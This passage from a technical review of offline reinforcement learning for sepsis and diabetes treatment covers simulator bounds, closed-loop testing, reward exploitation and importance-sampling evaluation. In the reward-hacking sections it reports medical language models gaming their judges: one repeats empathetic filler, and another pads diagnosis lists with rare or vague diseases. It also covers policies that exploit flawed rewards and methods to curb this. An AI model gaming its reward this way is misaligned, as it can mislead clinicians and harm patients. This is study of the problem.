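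The figure of 225 is probably optimistic for medicine, because the comparisons were made using the simulator's own reward function, which gives +1 for survival and −1 for death. Clinicians would sometimes disagree with each other, and they would have to assess simulated patients. The records were also unusually good, and data quality can affect how many comparisons are needed. In a robot-running task, Sim-OPRL needed 50 comparisons with data from random behaviour and 30 with data that included expert behaviour.

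### Inventing the effects of rare treatments

Pace and colleagues could check their policies because the "real" patients were simulated too. When a simulator is fitted to hospital records, researchers have no true environment to compare it with. For example, ICU-Sepsis, a widely used benchmark, turns MIMIC-III into a fixed simulator with 713 patient states and the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Researchers can calculate the value of any policy exactly in this simulator, but they can't check the result against a true environment.

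ICU-Sepsis estimates a treatment's effect in a state only if the records contain more than 20 instances of that treatment in that state. Of the combinations of state and treatment, 2,238 meet this threshold, or about one in eight. Without effects for the other 15,587, the simulator would stop whenever a policy chose one of them, so ICU-Sepsis uses invented effects for these.

By default, ICU-Sepsis uses the mean rule, which gives a rare treatment the average effect of the well-documented treatments in the same state. The software also offers the terminate rule, under which any patient who receives a rare treatment dies. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* compares the two rules. Survival is worth 1 and death 0, so a policy's value is the share of virtual patients who survive.

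Under the mean rule, a policy that picks doses at random has a value of 0.780, almost the same as the clinicians' 0.782. Under the terminate rule, the random policy's value falls to 0.008 and the clinicians' to 0.416.

The mean rule makes the random policy look better than it is because it treats an unusual dose as equivalent to a random choice among the usual ones. The terminate rule lowers the random policy's score because 98.9% of its patients receive at least one rare treatment. Even the clinicians give a rare treatment to 47.6% of patients at some point, since a patient's stay includes many decisions. Neither rule is realistic, because an unusual dose of vasopressor does not always kill but is unlikely to have the average effect of the doses that doctors normally choose.

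### Bounds instead of a single score

The researchers' solution is to treat the two values as the ends of an interval. If $J_{\text{term}}$ and $J_{\text{mean}}$ are a policy's values under the two rules, its true value $J$ satisfies

$$J_{\text{term}}(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi) \;\le\; J_{\text{mean}}(\pi)$$

The lower bound needs no assumption about the rare treatments, because none of them can be worse than certain death. The upper bound assumes *no hidden benefit*, which means that giving a rare treatment once, and then continuing with the policy, is no better for the patient than the average well-documented treatment would have been.

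Without this assumption, every patient who receives a rare treatment could survive, so the upper bound becomes $J_{\text{term}}(\pi) + p_\pi$, where $p_\pi$ is the share of patients who receive a rare treatment. For the clinicians, this is 0.416 + 0.476 = 0.892.

The table shows the intervals for five policies. The study ran BCQ in two versions, one of which could choose only well-documented treatments.

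| Policy | Patients given a rare treatment | Lower bound | Upper bound with no hidden benefit | Upper bound without the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only documented treatments | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| BCQ, documented treatments only | 0% | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| BCQ, all treatments | 13.3% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Clinicians | 47.6% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
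| Random doses | 98.9% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

A comparison is *certified* if one policy's lower bound is above the other's upper bound, since the first policy is then better whatever the rare treatments do, as long as the assumption holds. The best policy in the table is certified to beat the unrestricted version of BCQ even without the assumption, because its lower bound of 0.875 is above BCQ's upper bound of 0.838. The restricted version of BCQ is certified to beat the unrestricted one only if there is no hidden benefit. The margin is about 0.002, so the certificate would fail if rare treatments raised survival by 0.2 percentage points above the mean-rule value.

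Without the assumption, no policy is certified to beat either the clinicians or random doses. This is no reason to consider random doses, but ruling them out requires medical knowledge from elsewhere, because the documented part of the data is not enough.

The researchers then compared pairs of policies from 20 offline learning methods, trained on 50 datasets. Without the assumption, they could certify 53.5% of all comparisons, mostly because in many pairs neither policy ever used a rare treatment. When at least one policy sometimes chose rare treatments, they could certify only 6.6% of comparisons without the assumption and 46.3% with it. But half of the comparisons that needed the assumption failed once the hidden benefit reached 9% of its largest possible size.

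How plausible the assumption is depends on why a treatment is rare. It is reasonable if doctors avoid a dose because they have seen it do harm. But they may also never have considered the dose, or may have learned a wrong habit. The assumption excludes rare treatments that are better than the usual ones, and finding those is one reason to look for a new policy.

For a similar reason, ICU-Sepsis cannot measure how much a method loses by being cautious. Under either rule, the best policy that uses only documented treatments is also the best policy overall. A method that ignores rare treatments therefore loses nothing in the benchmark, even if one of those treatments would save lives in a hospital.

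### Errors that remain inside the bounds

To check the certificates, the researchers repeated the exercise on the handwritten sepsis simulator that Pace and colleagues used, where they could calculate every policy's true value. When the documented treatments had their exact effects, none of 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong. The theorem guarantees 110,330 of these, so only the other 41,907 tested the assumption of no hidden benefit. Rare treatments are mostly harmful in this simulator, which favours the assumption. In artificial decision problems where the researchers made rare actions beneficial, 2,342 of the 3,459 comparisons that needed the assumption were wrong.

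A real benchmark has only inexact effects even for documented treatments, because it estimates them from a limited number of patients. When the researchers estimated the effects from simulated hospital data, 10.6% of certified comparisons on the sepsis simulator were wrong. Most of these errors involved two policies that used only documented treatments, so better rules for rare treatments could not have prevented them. The researchers also tried rigorous confidence limits for the estimated effects, but with 2,000 to 10,000 hospital stays the intervals covered almost the entire range of possible values, and no comparisons could be certified.

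Missing information about patients caused even more errors. When the researchers removed diabetes from the patient's state, 43.7% of certified comparisons were wrong, compared with 7.5% when the state was complete. ICU-Sepsis also groups patients into a limited number of states, and nobody knows how much relevant information the grouping loses. Reporting an interval for every policy is still clearly better than reporting a single score, but the interval covers only the uncertainty about rare treatments.

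### Testing offline policies in a closed loop

Several of the studies above judged policies by how often they agreed with doctors. This doesn't show what would happen when a policy disagrees, because the next recorded state follows from the doctor's treatment. In a closed-loop test, the policy's own treatment determines the next state, and the policy chooses its next treatment from that state.

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built *MedGym*, a benchmark for testing treatment policies in simulation. They fitted a separate model to each of hundreds of sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. Each model combines simple physiological equations with a neural network that corrects them, and predicts six measurements under three continuously adjustable treatments, over any interval of time. This comes close to a digital twin, a simulator of one particular person.

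For the offline test, the training data came from a behaviour policy that had learned by trial and error in these models. The researchers then trained policies on the data and ran them for 96 simulated hours on ten patients. They used DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with a neural network, and a guarded version of CQL, which also penalises unfamiliar states and treatments. Each algorithm learned either from other patients' data or from data generated by the test patient's own model.

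| Policy | Source of training data | Final SOFA score | Time with lactate below 4 mmol/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | Trial and error in the patient's own model | 5.16 | 100% |
| DQN | Other patients | 9.34 | 78.8% |
| DQN | Same patient | 7.81 | 83.7% |
| Guarded CQL | Other patients | 7.06 | 89.6% |
| Guarded CQL | Same patient | 5.82 | 99.9% |

A lower SOFA score means less organ failure, so the cautious algorithm did better than DQN with both kinds of data. Neither algorithm matched the policy that had produced the data. With only ten patients, small differences in the table mean little, but the gap of more than two points between the two algorithms trained on data from other patients is substantial.

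Following whole trajectories also reveals dangers that averages hide. Wang and colleagues ran a second test on virtual patients with low blood pressure, with a target mean arterial pressure of 65 to 80 mmHg. Under guarded CQL trained on other patients, the average was within the target, at 77.6 mmHg, but only because pressures that were too high in some cases offset those that were too low in others. The patients spent about 35% of the time below 65 mmHg.

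The results for policies trained on the same patient show what might be possible, but a hospital could not achieve them today because Wang and colleagues fitted each patient's model to the entire recorded stay, which does not exist when treatment begins. They therefore treat these policies as an ideal reference. Even a complete record shows only how the patient responded to the treatments they received. For other treatments, the model depends on its equations and on the neural network's extrapolation.

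Learning was also easier in this test than it would be from a hospital's records, because the training data came from fitted models of the same kind as the test patients and the behaviour policy's choices did not depend on unrecorded information. If confounding by indication made a drug look harmful in the original records, the models may have learned this error. The policies would then learn it too, and would score better in the closed-loop test for avoiding the drug.

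Researchers have good reason to reject a policy that fails in MedGym, because it has failed under favourable conditions, but success there shows only that the policy works if patients respond as the models predict. With enough virtual patients, researchers can calculate a policy's value in simulation as precisely as they like, but adding more cannot reduce the uncertainty in the assumptions about how patients respond. The diabetes researchers discovered that their simulator understated the risk of low glucose only when they compared it with people in clinical trials.

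## How the policy exploits errors in the learned reward

A wrong reward can make a policy unsafe even if the simulator is perfect. The optimiser selects the treatments with the highest learned reward, and some of them score highly only because the reward overestimates their benefit. A policy can therefore raise the learned reward without raising patient benefit, which researchers call reward exploitation or reward hacking. This requires no intention from the program, because it results from choosing the highest of several uncertain scores.

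### Why maximisation selects for error

For a patient in a given state, write the learned reward of treatment $a$ as

$$\hat r(a) = b(a) + e(a)$$

where $b(a)$ is the true benefit and $e(a)$ the error. Suppose the error averages zero for every treatment, so the learned reward is not biased for or against any of them. Let $a^*$ be the treatment with the greatest benefit and $\hat a$ the one with the highest learned reward. The optimiser picks $\hat a$, so

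$$b(\hat a) + e(\hat a) \;\ge\; b(a^*) + e(a^*)$$

Rearranging gives

$$e(\hat a) - e(a^*) \;\ge\; b(a^*) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; 0$$

The chosen treatment's error is therefore at least as large as the best treatment's. Since the best treatment's error averages zero, the chosen treatment's error averages zero or more, and its learned reward tends to overstate its benefit. The benefit lost by not choosing the best treatment cannot exceed the difference between the two errors. The same argument applies to whole policies, with returns in place of rewards.

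Suppose a program picks the dose with the highest learned reward from ten doses that all have a true benefit of 0. Doctors often gave five of them, and the errors in those doses' learned rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1. They rarely gave the other five, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. (Chance alone would produce this difference if each common dose had 100 times as many patients as each rare one.) If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the program picks a rare dose about 19 times in 20. The learned reward of the chosen dose averages almost 1.2, but its true benefit is 0.

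If the rare doses are harmful, with a true benefit of −0.5 each, the optimiser still picks one of them about four times in five. The learned reward of its chosen dose averages about 0.7, while patients lose about 0.4 on average. Searching over more rare doses also increases the overestimate. With 50 rare doses instead of five, all with a true benefit of 0, the highest learned reward would average about 2.2.

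### Where the errors come from

The reward may omit something that matters. If a sepsis reward has no term for kidney damage, it overrates every treatment that keeps patients alive but damages their kidneys. Collecting more records does not reduce this error, and researchers can remove it only by changing the reward.

A learned reward may also include every relevant factor but be poorly fitted, because the judges made mistakes or compared too few trajectories. More comparisons reduce random errors, mainly for treatments that appear in those comparisons, but do not correct mistakes that the judges make consistently.

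Finally, the reward may be right while extrapolation error makes the estimated values $Q(s,a)$ wrong. This can look like reward exploitation, but the policy does not achieve a high learned reward when run. Running it in a good simulator can show which error occurred. If the policy collects much less learned reward than $Q$ predicted, the values were wrong. If it collects the predicted reward but the virtual patients do badly, the reward was wrong. In hospital records, all of these errors can produce a policy with a high estimated value, which makes them hard to distinguish.

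### Experiments with diabetes and a pandemic

In an early systematic study of reward exploitation, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments. They scored the policies with a second reward, which they treated as the true one. For five of the nine flawed rewards, more capable policies achieved a lower true reward. In four of these cases, the true reward fell suddenly once the neural network reached a certain size, so the drop was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

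One environment simulates a COVID-19 outbreak in a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day, the policy tightens, relaxes or keeps the restrictions, which have five levels. The true reward includes health, the economy and political cost, but the flawed reward omits the last of these. Larger networks learned to tighten restrictions early, when few people were in intensive care, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But strict rules without visible signs of infection may cause unrest, a political cost that the flawed reward did not count.

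Another environment uses a version of the Virginia–Padova diabetes simulator, in which the policy makes a decision about insulin every five minutes. The flawed reward was a medical index of the risk from dangerous glucose levels, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment to the patient. Policies with larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, their treatment cost more overall. Most doctors would probably call this a success, and it counts as a failure only for a patient who cannot afford the insulin. Whether the reward contains an error therefore depends on whose idea of benefit researchers adopt.

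*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reverses the roles. Its true reward measures the patient's health, and its flawed reward prioritises saving money on insulin. The two rewards are positively correlated under an ordinary treatment policy, probably because patients whose glucose is already normal need less insulin. The optimiser then lowers the dose for patients who need it. The true reward fell from −72.6 thousand under the ordinary policy to −599.0 thousand under the policy optimised for the flawed reward. In the pandemic simulator, where the flawed reward again omitted political cost, the true reward fell from −12.26 to −29.57.

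The problem in the diabetes result could also affect rewards learned from hospital records, where confounding by indication can make low doses look better than they are. A reward can have this flaw even if it correlates well with outcomes. Pan and colleagues found that most of their flawed rewards were positively correlated with the true ones, even for policies that exploited them.

These rewards were handwritten, but Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a learned one, a small model fitted to people's preferences between a language model's answers. They used a larger, more reliable reward model as the true reward. Optimising the language model against the small reward model reduced its score under the larger one from 16.37 to 9.16.

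In all these experiments, the programs could discover exploits by trial and error, which an offline program cannot do. The derivation above still applies offline, because it requires only taking a maximum over estimates that contain errors.

### Stable patients who do not improve

Xu and colleagues argue that a policy can easily exploit small rewards given at every step for good measurements. Suppose a policy earns one point for every hour that a patient's blood pressure stays within a target range. It earns 72 points if vasopressors keep the patient in that range for 72 hours, but only 24 if the patient recovers and leaves after 24 hours, so optimisation would favour the first course of treatment.

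Xu and colleagues conclude that policies trained on such rewards keep patients in a "safe but non-improving state". They infer this from scores calculated on old records, and did not observe a policy keeping a real or virtual patient in this state. They checked each candidate reward against survival and stable organ function, and also measured how well a trajectory's total reward matched efficiency, defined as improvement in the patient's measurements minus a penalty for the doses. Simple shaped rewards often did well on the first check but badly on efficiency.

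The medR paper also cites low estimated policy values for ventilation and dialysis. For ventilation, the standard combination of outcome and intermediate rewards led to a value of −24.30, and the reward designed by medR led to −18.96, with confidence intervals that do not overlap. For dialysis, the values were −35.57 and −34.73 respectively. Both intervals start near −52 and end between −20 and −16, so there is no evidence of a difference. All these values also depend on another reward, which a language model wrote for the evaluation.

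Their remedy rewards changes in the patient's condition:

$$r_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}, t+1) - \Phi(s_t, t) - \lambda\, c(a_t)$$

The potential $\Phi$ is a score for the patient's condition. It is higher when important measurements are close to normal, gives less weight to old measurements, and shrinks as time passes. The last term is a penalty for the dose $a_t$, scaled by $\lambda$. A language model chooses the measurements and writes the formula as code.

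This prevents a policy from earning points for each hour a patient is stable. If $\gamma = 1$ and $\Phi$ did not shrink with time, the policy would earn nothing for a patient who stayed at 0.5. Because $\Phi$ does shrink, the policy loses a little at every step, which Xu and colleagues say forces the program to stabilise patients early.

The formula supports only part of this claim. As in potential shaping, most of the potentials cancel if the optimiser uses the same $\gamma$. The return over $T$ steps is

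$$\gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_T, T) - \Phi(s_0, 0) - \text{discounted dose charges}$$

The return depends on the patient's final condition, the length of the trajectory and the amount of treatment. If every trajectory lasts 72 hours, a patient who recovers after ten hours gets the same return as one who recovers after 60, apart from the penalties for doses. When trajectories vary in length, the reward favours those that end early with the patient in good condition.

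Because the medR reward has no separate term for death, the shrinking potential can also make death score higher than survival. Suppose $\gamma = 1$, the patient's condition starts at 0.4, and the time factor falls from 1 to 0.1 over 72 hours. Before dose penalties, a patient who reaches a condition of 0.8 by the end has a return of 0.08 − 0.4 = −0.32, and one who dies with a condition of 0 has a return of −0.40. If the treatment that saves the first patient adds more than 0.08 in dose penalties, death has the higher return, and optimisation will favour it. Whether this could happen in practice depends on the code the language model writes.

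Removing the potential from medR reduced the efficiency measure from 0.61 to 0.49 for ventilation, but only from 0.69 to 0.65 for sepsis. Both the measure and the medR reward favour improvement and penalise doses, so part of medR's advantage comes from this similarity.

### Pleasing a language-model judge

Researchers have observed exploitation directly in language models that learn to consult or diagnose. During the training of Doctor-R1, the consultation model that learned from simulated patients, Lai and colleagues read about 50 high-scoring conversations a day. Early on, they found that the model repeated empathetic but uninformative statements because these raised its empathy score. They describe the instances as minor.

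Raising a reply's empathy score from 0 to the maximum of 5 adds only about 0.08 to its reward, on a scale from −1 to 1. But a sympathetic phrase is easier to produce than a good diagnostic question, which requires medical knowledge. The evaluator that gives the scores is a language model with 8 billion parameters. In a comparison on 40 cases, its rankings had a correlation of only about 0.24 with those of physicians, so its scores may contain many errors that a policy could exploit.

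In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) report two other shortcuts. They trained a model on 959 pathology cases to list possible diagnoses, and a larger language model checked whether the correct one was on the list. The model began adding rare diseases to its list for every case because they were occasionally correct. Some of its diagnoses were impossible for the patient's sex. It also gave diagnoses so vague that the checker accepted them for many different diseases.

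The researchers added a penalty for diagnoses that contradict the facts of the case. To catch vague answers, they compared each diagnosis with the wrong alternatives listed in the original case report. A diagnosis that matched most of these too was too broad to be useful. They also replaced the hit-or-miss reward with one that favours short lists with the correct diagnosis near the top, which cut the average list from 9.56 diseases to 7.39 and raised the share of correct final diagnoses from 31.4% to 38.2%.

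People could recognise these shortcuts by reading the model's answers. But a sepsis policy outputs only doses, and if it gives slightly too much fluid, each dose may still look reasonable.

### Staying close to a reference policy

A learned reward is usually most accurate for the kind of treatment that researchers used to fit or design it. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define reward hacking relative to a reference policy, which in medicine could be what clinicians already do. Their definition requires the learned and true rewards to be positively correlated for the states and treatments this policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the learned reward leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves.

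Let $\rho$ be this correlation, $\pi_0$ the reference policy and $\pi$ the new one. If $\pi$ uses only combinations of state and treatment that also occur under $\pi_0$, they prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_0)}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $J$ and $\hat J$ are the discounted averages per step of the true and the learned reward, and $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the standard deviations of these rewards under the reference policy. The divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far apart the two policies are:

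$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}\right] - 1$$

where $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of steps on which policy $\pi$ gives treatment $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted.

Suppose $\rho = 0.8$ and the new policy raises the learned reward by 0.5 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 0.36, the true reward rises by at least (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.6) / 0.8, or about 0.18 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the lower limit is −0.125, so patients might be worse off. The divergence grows quickly when a policy favours rare treatments. If a combination of state and treatment makes up 1% of steps under the clinicians and 20% under the new policy, $\chi^2$ is at least 3.6. The theorem then rules out harm only if the learned reward rises by more than 1.1 standard deviations.

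Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximise the learned reward minus a penalty for divergence. They compared this with the more common approach of penalising only differences in the *actions* the two policies choose in the same state. The table shows the median true reward over five runs for the best version of each approach.

| Policy | Diabetes (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −12.26 |
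| Flawed reward, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Flawed reward, penalty on actions only | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| Flawed reward, penalty that includes the states reached | −47.6 | −10.24 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −2.65 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, but the penalty on actions barely improved on the reference policy. The penalty that includes states achieved about 86% of the possible improvement for diabetes and about 21% for the pandemic. When the reward omitted political cost, staying close to the reference policy kept the damage small but could not make up for the missing goal.

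The difference between the two penalties matters for long treatments. A policy that gives slightly less insulin every five minutes stays close to the reference policy at each decision, but the patient's glucose gradually moves far outside the healthy range. An extra 100 millilitres of fluid in each of 18 steps adds up to 1.8 litres. Offline methods that only exclude unusual treatments in each state, such as BCQ, therefore protect only weakly against a flawed reward.

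Pan and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tried to detect bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one. For 13 pandemic policies, a detector based on one measure of the average difference in actions rated a bad policy as more suspect than an acceptable one only 45% of the time, which is no better than chance. A detector based on the range of the differences was right 88% of the time, but it performed poorly in one of the traffic tests.

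This approach needs a reference policy that is good enough to stay close to. It also needs an estimate of which states the new policy would reach, which Laidlaw and colleagues obtained by running the policy in a simulator. Researchers cannot measure $\rho$, because they do not know the true reward. The published results for each method use the penalty strength that performed best on the true reward, so they are probably better than researchers could achieve without knowing that reward.

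### Optimising for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has a given correlation $\rho$ with the learned one under the reference policy. They then look for the policy that does best under the least favourable of these functions. If $G$ is the gain in learned reward in standard deviations, the guaranteed gain in true reward is

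$$\rho\, G - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}$$

In the example with $\rho = 0.8$, $G = 0.5$ and $\chi^2 = 0.36$, this gives 0.20 instead of 0.18. The improvement is small because both methods penalise the same divergence.

Their policies had higher worst-case rewards than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, and competitive true rewards. The first result is unsurprising, since the method maximises the worst-case reward. A more informative test used 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each level of correlation. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, the worst-case policy had the highest average reward and the least variation over a wide range of correlations.

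A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. For the pandemic, these were infections, the level of restrictions and smooth changes between levels. This version did best when only the weights were uncertain, but it lost much of its advantage when the evaluation included political cost, which its features left out. The assumption therefore makes a method more vulnerable to missing features. The researchers did not use this version for diabetes because they thought it was hard to choose suitable health features without knowing what clinicians wanted.

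Liu and colleagues also found that policies trained with the original method of Laidlaw and colleagues still used some combinations of state and action that the reference policy never produced. The neural network that estimates divergence in the original method had not trained for long enough, and more training reduced the problem. The guarantees depend on an accurate estimate of divergence, which is hardest to get for rare events. Like the original method, the method of Liu and colleagues needs a trusted reference policy and an assumed value for $\rho$. It does not need new judgements.

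A simpler way to allow for uncertainty is to fit several reward functions separately, for example to different random samples of the same judgements. Researchers then optimise the policy against the lowest score from this reward ensemble, or against the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. In the ten-dose example, if the ensemble measured the errors correctly, subtracting two standard deviations from each score would reduce the chance of picking a rare dose from 95% to about 13%.

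An ensemble of reward models needs neither new feedback nor a reference policy, but it can detect only errors on which its members disagree. If no discharge summary mentions a patient's later memory problems, no member's reward will account for them. In Liu and colleagues' test on a language model, an ensemble achieved a true reward only slightly higher than the reference policy's, and its worst-case reward was lower than that of their own method.

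### Repairing the reward with new feedback

Omissions usually require new information. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a flawed reward and learn a correction from people's comparisons. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, works in cycles:

1. The program optimises a policy for the current reward.
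2. It runs this policy and a reference policy to produce trajectories.
3. A judge says which trajectory in each pair is better.
4. The program adjusts the correction to fit all the judgements so far, and the cycle repeats.

This focuses the judge on the behaviour the flawed reward encourages. Suppose the flawed reward gives 10 points to a cheap treatment that leaves glucose too high and 6 points to the reference treatment, but the judge prefers the reference treatment. The program could raise the reference treatment's score above 10 or lower the cheap treatment's score below 6. It favours lowering the cheap treatment's score, because raising the reference treatment's score would also reward the reference treatment's mistakes. Where the original reward already ranks a pair correctly, the program tries to leave the scores unchanged.

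The researchers tested the method on the same diabetes and pandemic simulators, with three runs each. After two corrections, it achieved a higher true reward than any of the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch and staying close to the reference policy. Its final policies matched or beat all the alternatives and did better than the reference policy. The method kept its advantage even when the reference policy was a randomly initialised program, so the reference policy does not have to be trusted as long as it provides a useful contrast.

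Optimising the repaired reward for longer gave the same or better results in the pandemic simulator, but eventually worsened performance in the diabetes simulator. One explanation is that the repair covers only the exploits that earlier policies revealed, and longer optimisation finds others.

The researchers also simulated the judgements using the true reward. A clinician would make more mistakes and might not notice harm that develops slowly. Step 2 is an even bigger obstacle in medicine, because it requires running a policy that may be exploiting its reward. With real patients, this would be the kind of experiment that offline learning is meant to avoid. Simulated trajectories solve this problem only if the simulator includes the harm, since clinicians cannot object to kidney damage if the simulator doesn't model kidney function.

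### Hard exclusions

Researchers can forbid certain results instead of correcting the reward, as with Doctor-R1's fixed score of −1 for unsafe replies. In one case, a simulated patient with a slipped disc had severe back pain that painkillers did not relieve. The model's reply suggested seeing a specialist and included questions about numbness and weakness in the legs, but none about bladder or bowel problems, which can signal an emergency. Under the ordinary weighted sum, this reply would have earned about +0.30, because good scores for accuracy and reasoning outweighed the poor one for safety.

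Lai and colleagues also trained a version without this rule, which gave unsafe replies in 1.80% of test cases, compared with 0.80% with the rule. On 500 cases, this would be nine unsafe replies against four, so the estimate is uncertain. The researchers also used their own evaluator to identify unsafe replies, so this test could not have revealed whether the model had learned to exploit errors in the evaluator's safety scores.

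Exclusions need neither a reference policy nor new feedback during training, but someone has to anticipate each danger and be able to measure it. A maximum vasopressor dose is easy to enforce, but a rule against unnecessary organ damage would require knowing how much damage each treatment causes, which is part of what the learned reward was supposed to estimate.

### When a wrong reward does little harm

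Offline algorithms may be less vulnerable to a wrong reward than the experiments in simulators suggest. Laidlaw and colleagues leave open whether offline algorithms could prevent reward hacking. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that they sometimes can. On many benchmark datasets, offline algorithms learned good and safe policies even when the researchers replaced all the rewards with zeros or reversed their signs.

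The explanation is pessimism combined with a particular kind of data. In the earlier example, treatment A had an average reward of 0.6 over 500 patients, and treatment B had 0.8 over four. With a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$ and all rewards set to zero, A scores −0.04 and B −0.50. With the signs reversed, A scores −0.64 and B −1.30. The program picks A every time because A has more data. Over many steps, pessimism favours policies that stay in well-documented situations. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct.

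Preferring well-documented treatments leads to good care only if those treatments are good. Suppose another 500 patients received treatment C and had an average reward of 0.3. With the signs of the rewards reversed, C scores −0.34 and beats A, although C is the worst of the three treatments. Li and colleagues prove that a program can learn a nearly optimal policy from a wrong reward if the data meet certain conditions. Roughly, every policy that stays within the records over the long term must already be close to the best one.

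In some robot benchmarks, a trajectory ends when the robot falls over. Long trajectories therefore show good behaviour, and a program that tries to stay within the data learns to keep the robot upright. In hospital records, a long trajectory does not necessarily show good treatment. A short sepsis trajectory may mean that the patient died or recovered quickly, and a long one may mean that the patient remained seriously ill.

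Even if the learned reward is wrong, pessimism should still give some protection against extreme doses, because they are rare in hospital records. It gives little protection where doctors disagree. If many patients received more fluid and many received less, both treatments are well documented, and the policy chooses between them based on the learned reward.

A pessimistic policy may perform well because it copies good doctors, whatever reward it was trained on, which makes learned rewards harder to evaluate. Researchers can test whether the learned reward contributes anything by training the same algorithm on the same records with all rewards set to zero or randomly shuffled. If the resulting policy does just as well, the original policy's performance is no evidence that the learned reward tracks patient benefit.

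## Estimating the value of an untried policy from old records

Researchers must compare the policies produced by a learned reward and by its alternatives to find out whether the learned reward helps. Without a trial or a trustworthy simulator, they have only the records of patients whose doctors followed other policies. Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's value from these records.

Because a policy can exploit errors in the learned reward, researchers also need to estimate a recorded outcome, such as survival, under that policy. Importance sampling does this by giving more weight to patients whose treatment agreed with the policy. Fitted Q-evaluation predicts the policy's return with a function fitted to all the records, and doubly robust estimation combines the two methods.

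### Reweighting the patients who match

In importance sampling, each patient's weight is the probability of the recorded treatments under the new policy $\pi$, divided by their probability under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$:

$$w_i = \prod_{t=0}^{T_i} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}, \qquad \hat J_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, G_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of patients, $T_i$ is patient $i$'s last step and $G_i$ is their return. Suppose there is only one decision, doctors give a high dose to 20 of 100 similar patients, and the new policy always gives a high dose. Each of the 20 has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and the other 80 have a weight of 0. If 15 of the 20 survive, the estimated survival rate is 5 × 15 / 100, or 75%.

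The method assumes that doctors sometimes gave each treatment the policy might choose, that the probabilities in $\pi_b$ are correct, and that the state includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If these assumptions hold, the estimate is right on average over many datasets, but its variance can be high, so the estimate from any one dataset can be far from the average.

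### Sixteen patients out of 10,000

Sepsis treatment involves up to 18 decisions, and their probabilities multiply. Suppose the policy always picks a single treatment at each step, and clinicians choose the same one 70% of the time. The probability that all 18 match is 0.7¹⁸, or about 0.0016. Of 10,000 patients, about 16 match completely, and each has a weight of about 614. Everyone else has a weight of zero, including patients whose doctors departed from the policy only once.

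If 80% of patients would survive under the policy, about 13 of the matching patients survive on average. Each survivor adds 6.1 percentage points to the estimate, so chance variation in the number of survivors gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 22 points. If 20 patients happen to match and 18 of them survive, the estimated survival rate is over 110%.

Weighted importance sampling avoids such impossible results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

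$$\hat J_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The estimate is now 18 out of 20, or 90%. The division lowers the variance but introduces a bias, which shrinks as the data grow. With a single patient, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that patient's return under the doctors' treatment, however different the new policy is. But the weighted version still relies on the same few people. With 16 matching patients and a survival rate of 80%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points.

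Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the decisions up to that step, since later treatments cannot have affected it. A patient whose treatment matches the policy for only the first six steps still contributes those six rewards. The method makes no difference when the only reward comes at the end, as with survival. A learned reward at every step can therefore be easier to evaluate precisely than survival, the outcome it is supposed to represent.

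### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an estimate as precise as the reweighted data do. A common approximation is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example above, it is 16. If the weights of the matching patients differ, it is lower.

The best-known case is the sepsis evaluation by Gottesman and colleagues, which started with 3,855 patients. When they tested a policy that always picks one of the 25 combinations of doses, on average only 25 patients had a weight above zero. They call this number the effective sample size, although the formula for effective sample size would give at most 25 and probably less. Even for a policy that always picks the clinicians' most common choice, only 167 patients matched.

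The matching patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 in the whole dataset, because a short stay has fewer decisions on which the doctors and the policy can disagree. At 70% agreement per step, about 12% of six-step stays match, but only 0.16% of 18-step stays do. In theory, the few long stays that match make up for this by receiving large weights, but a sample of 25 may not include any.

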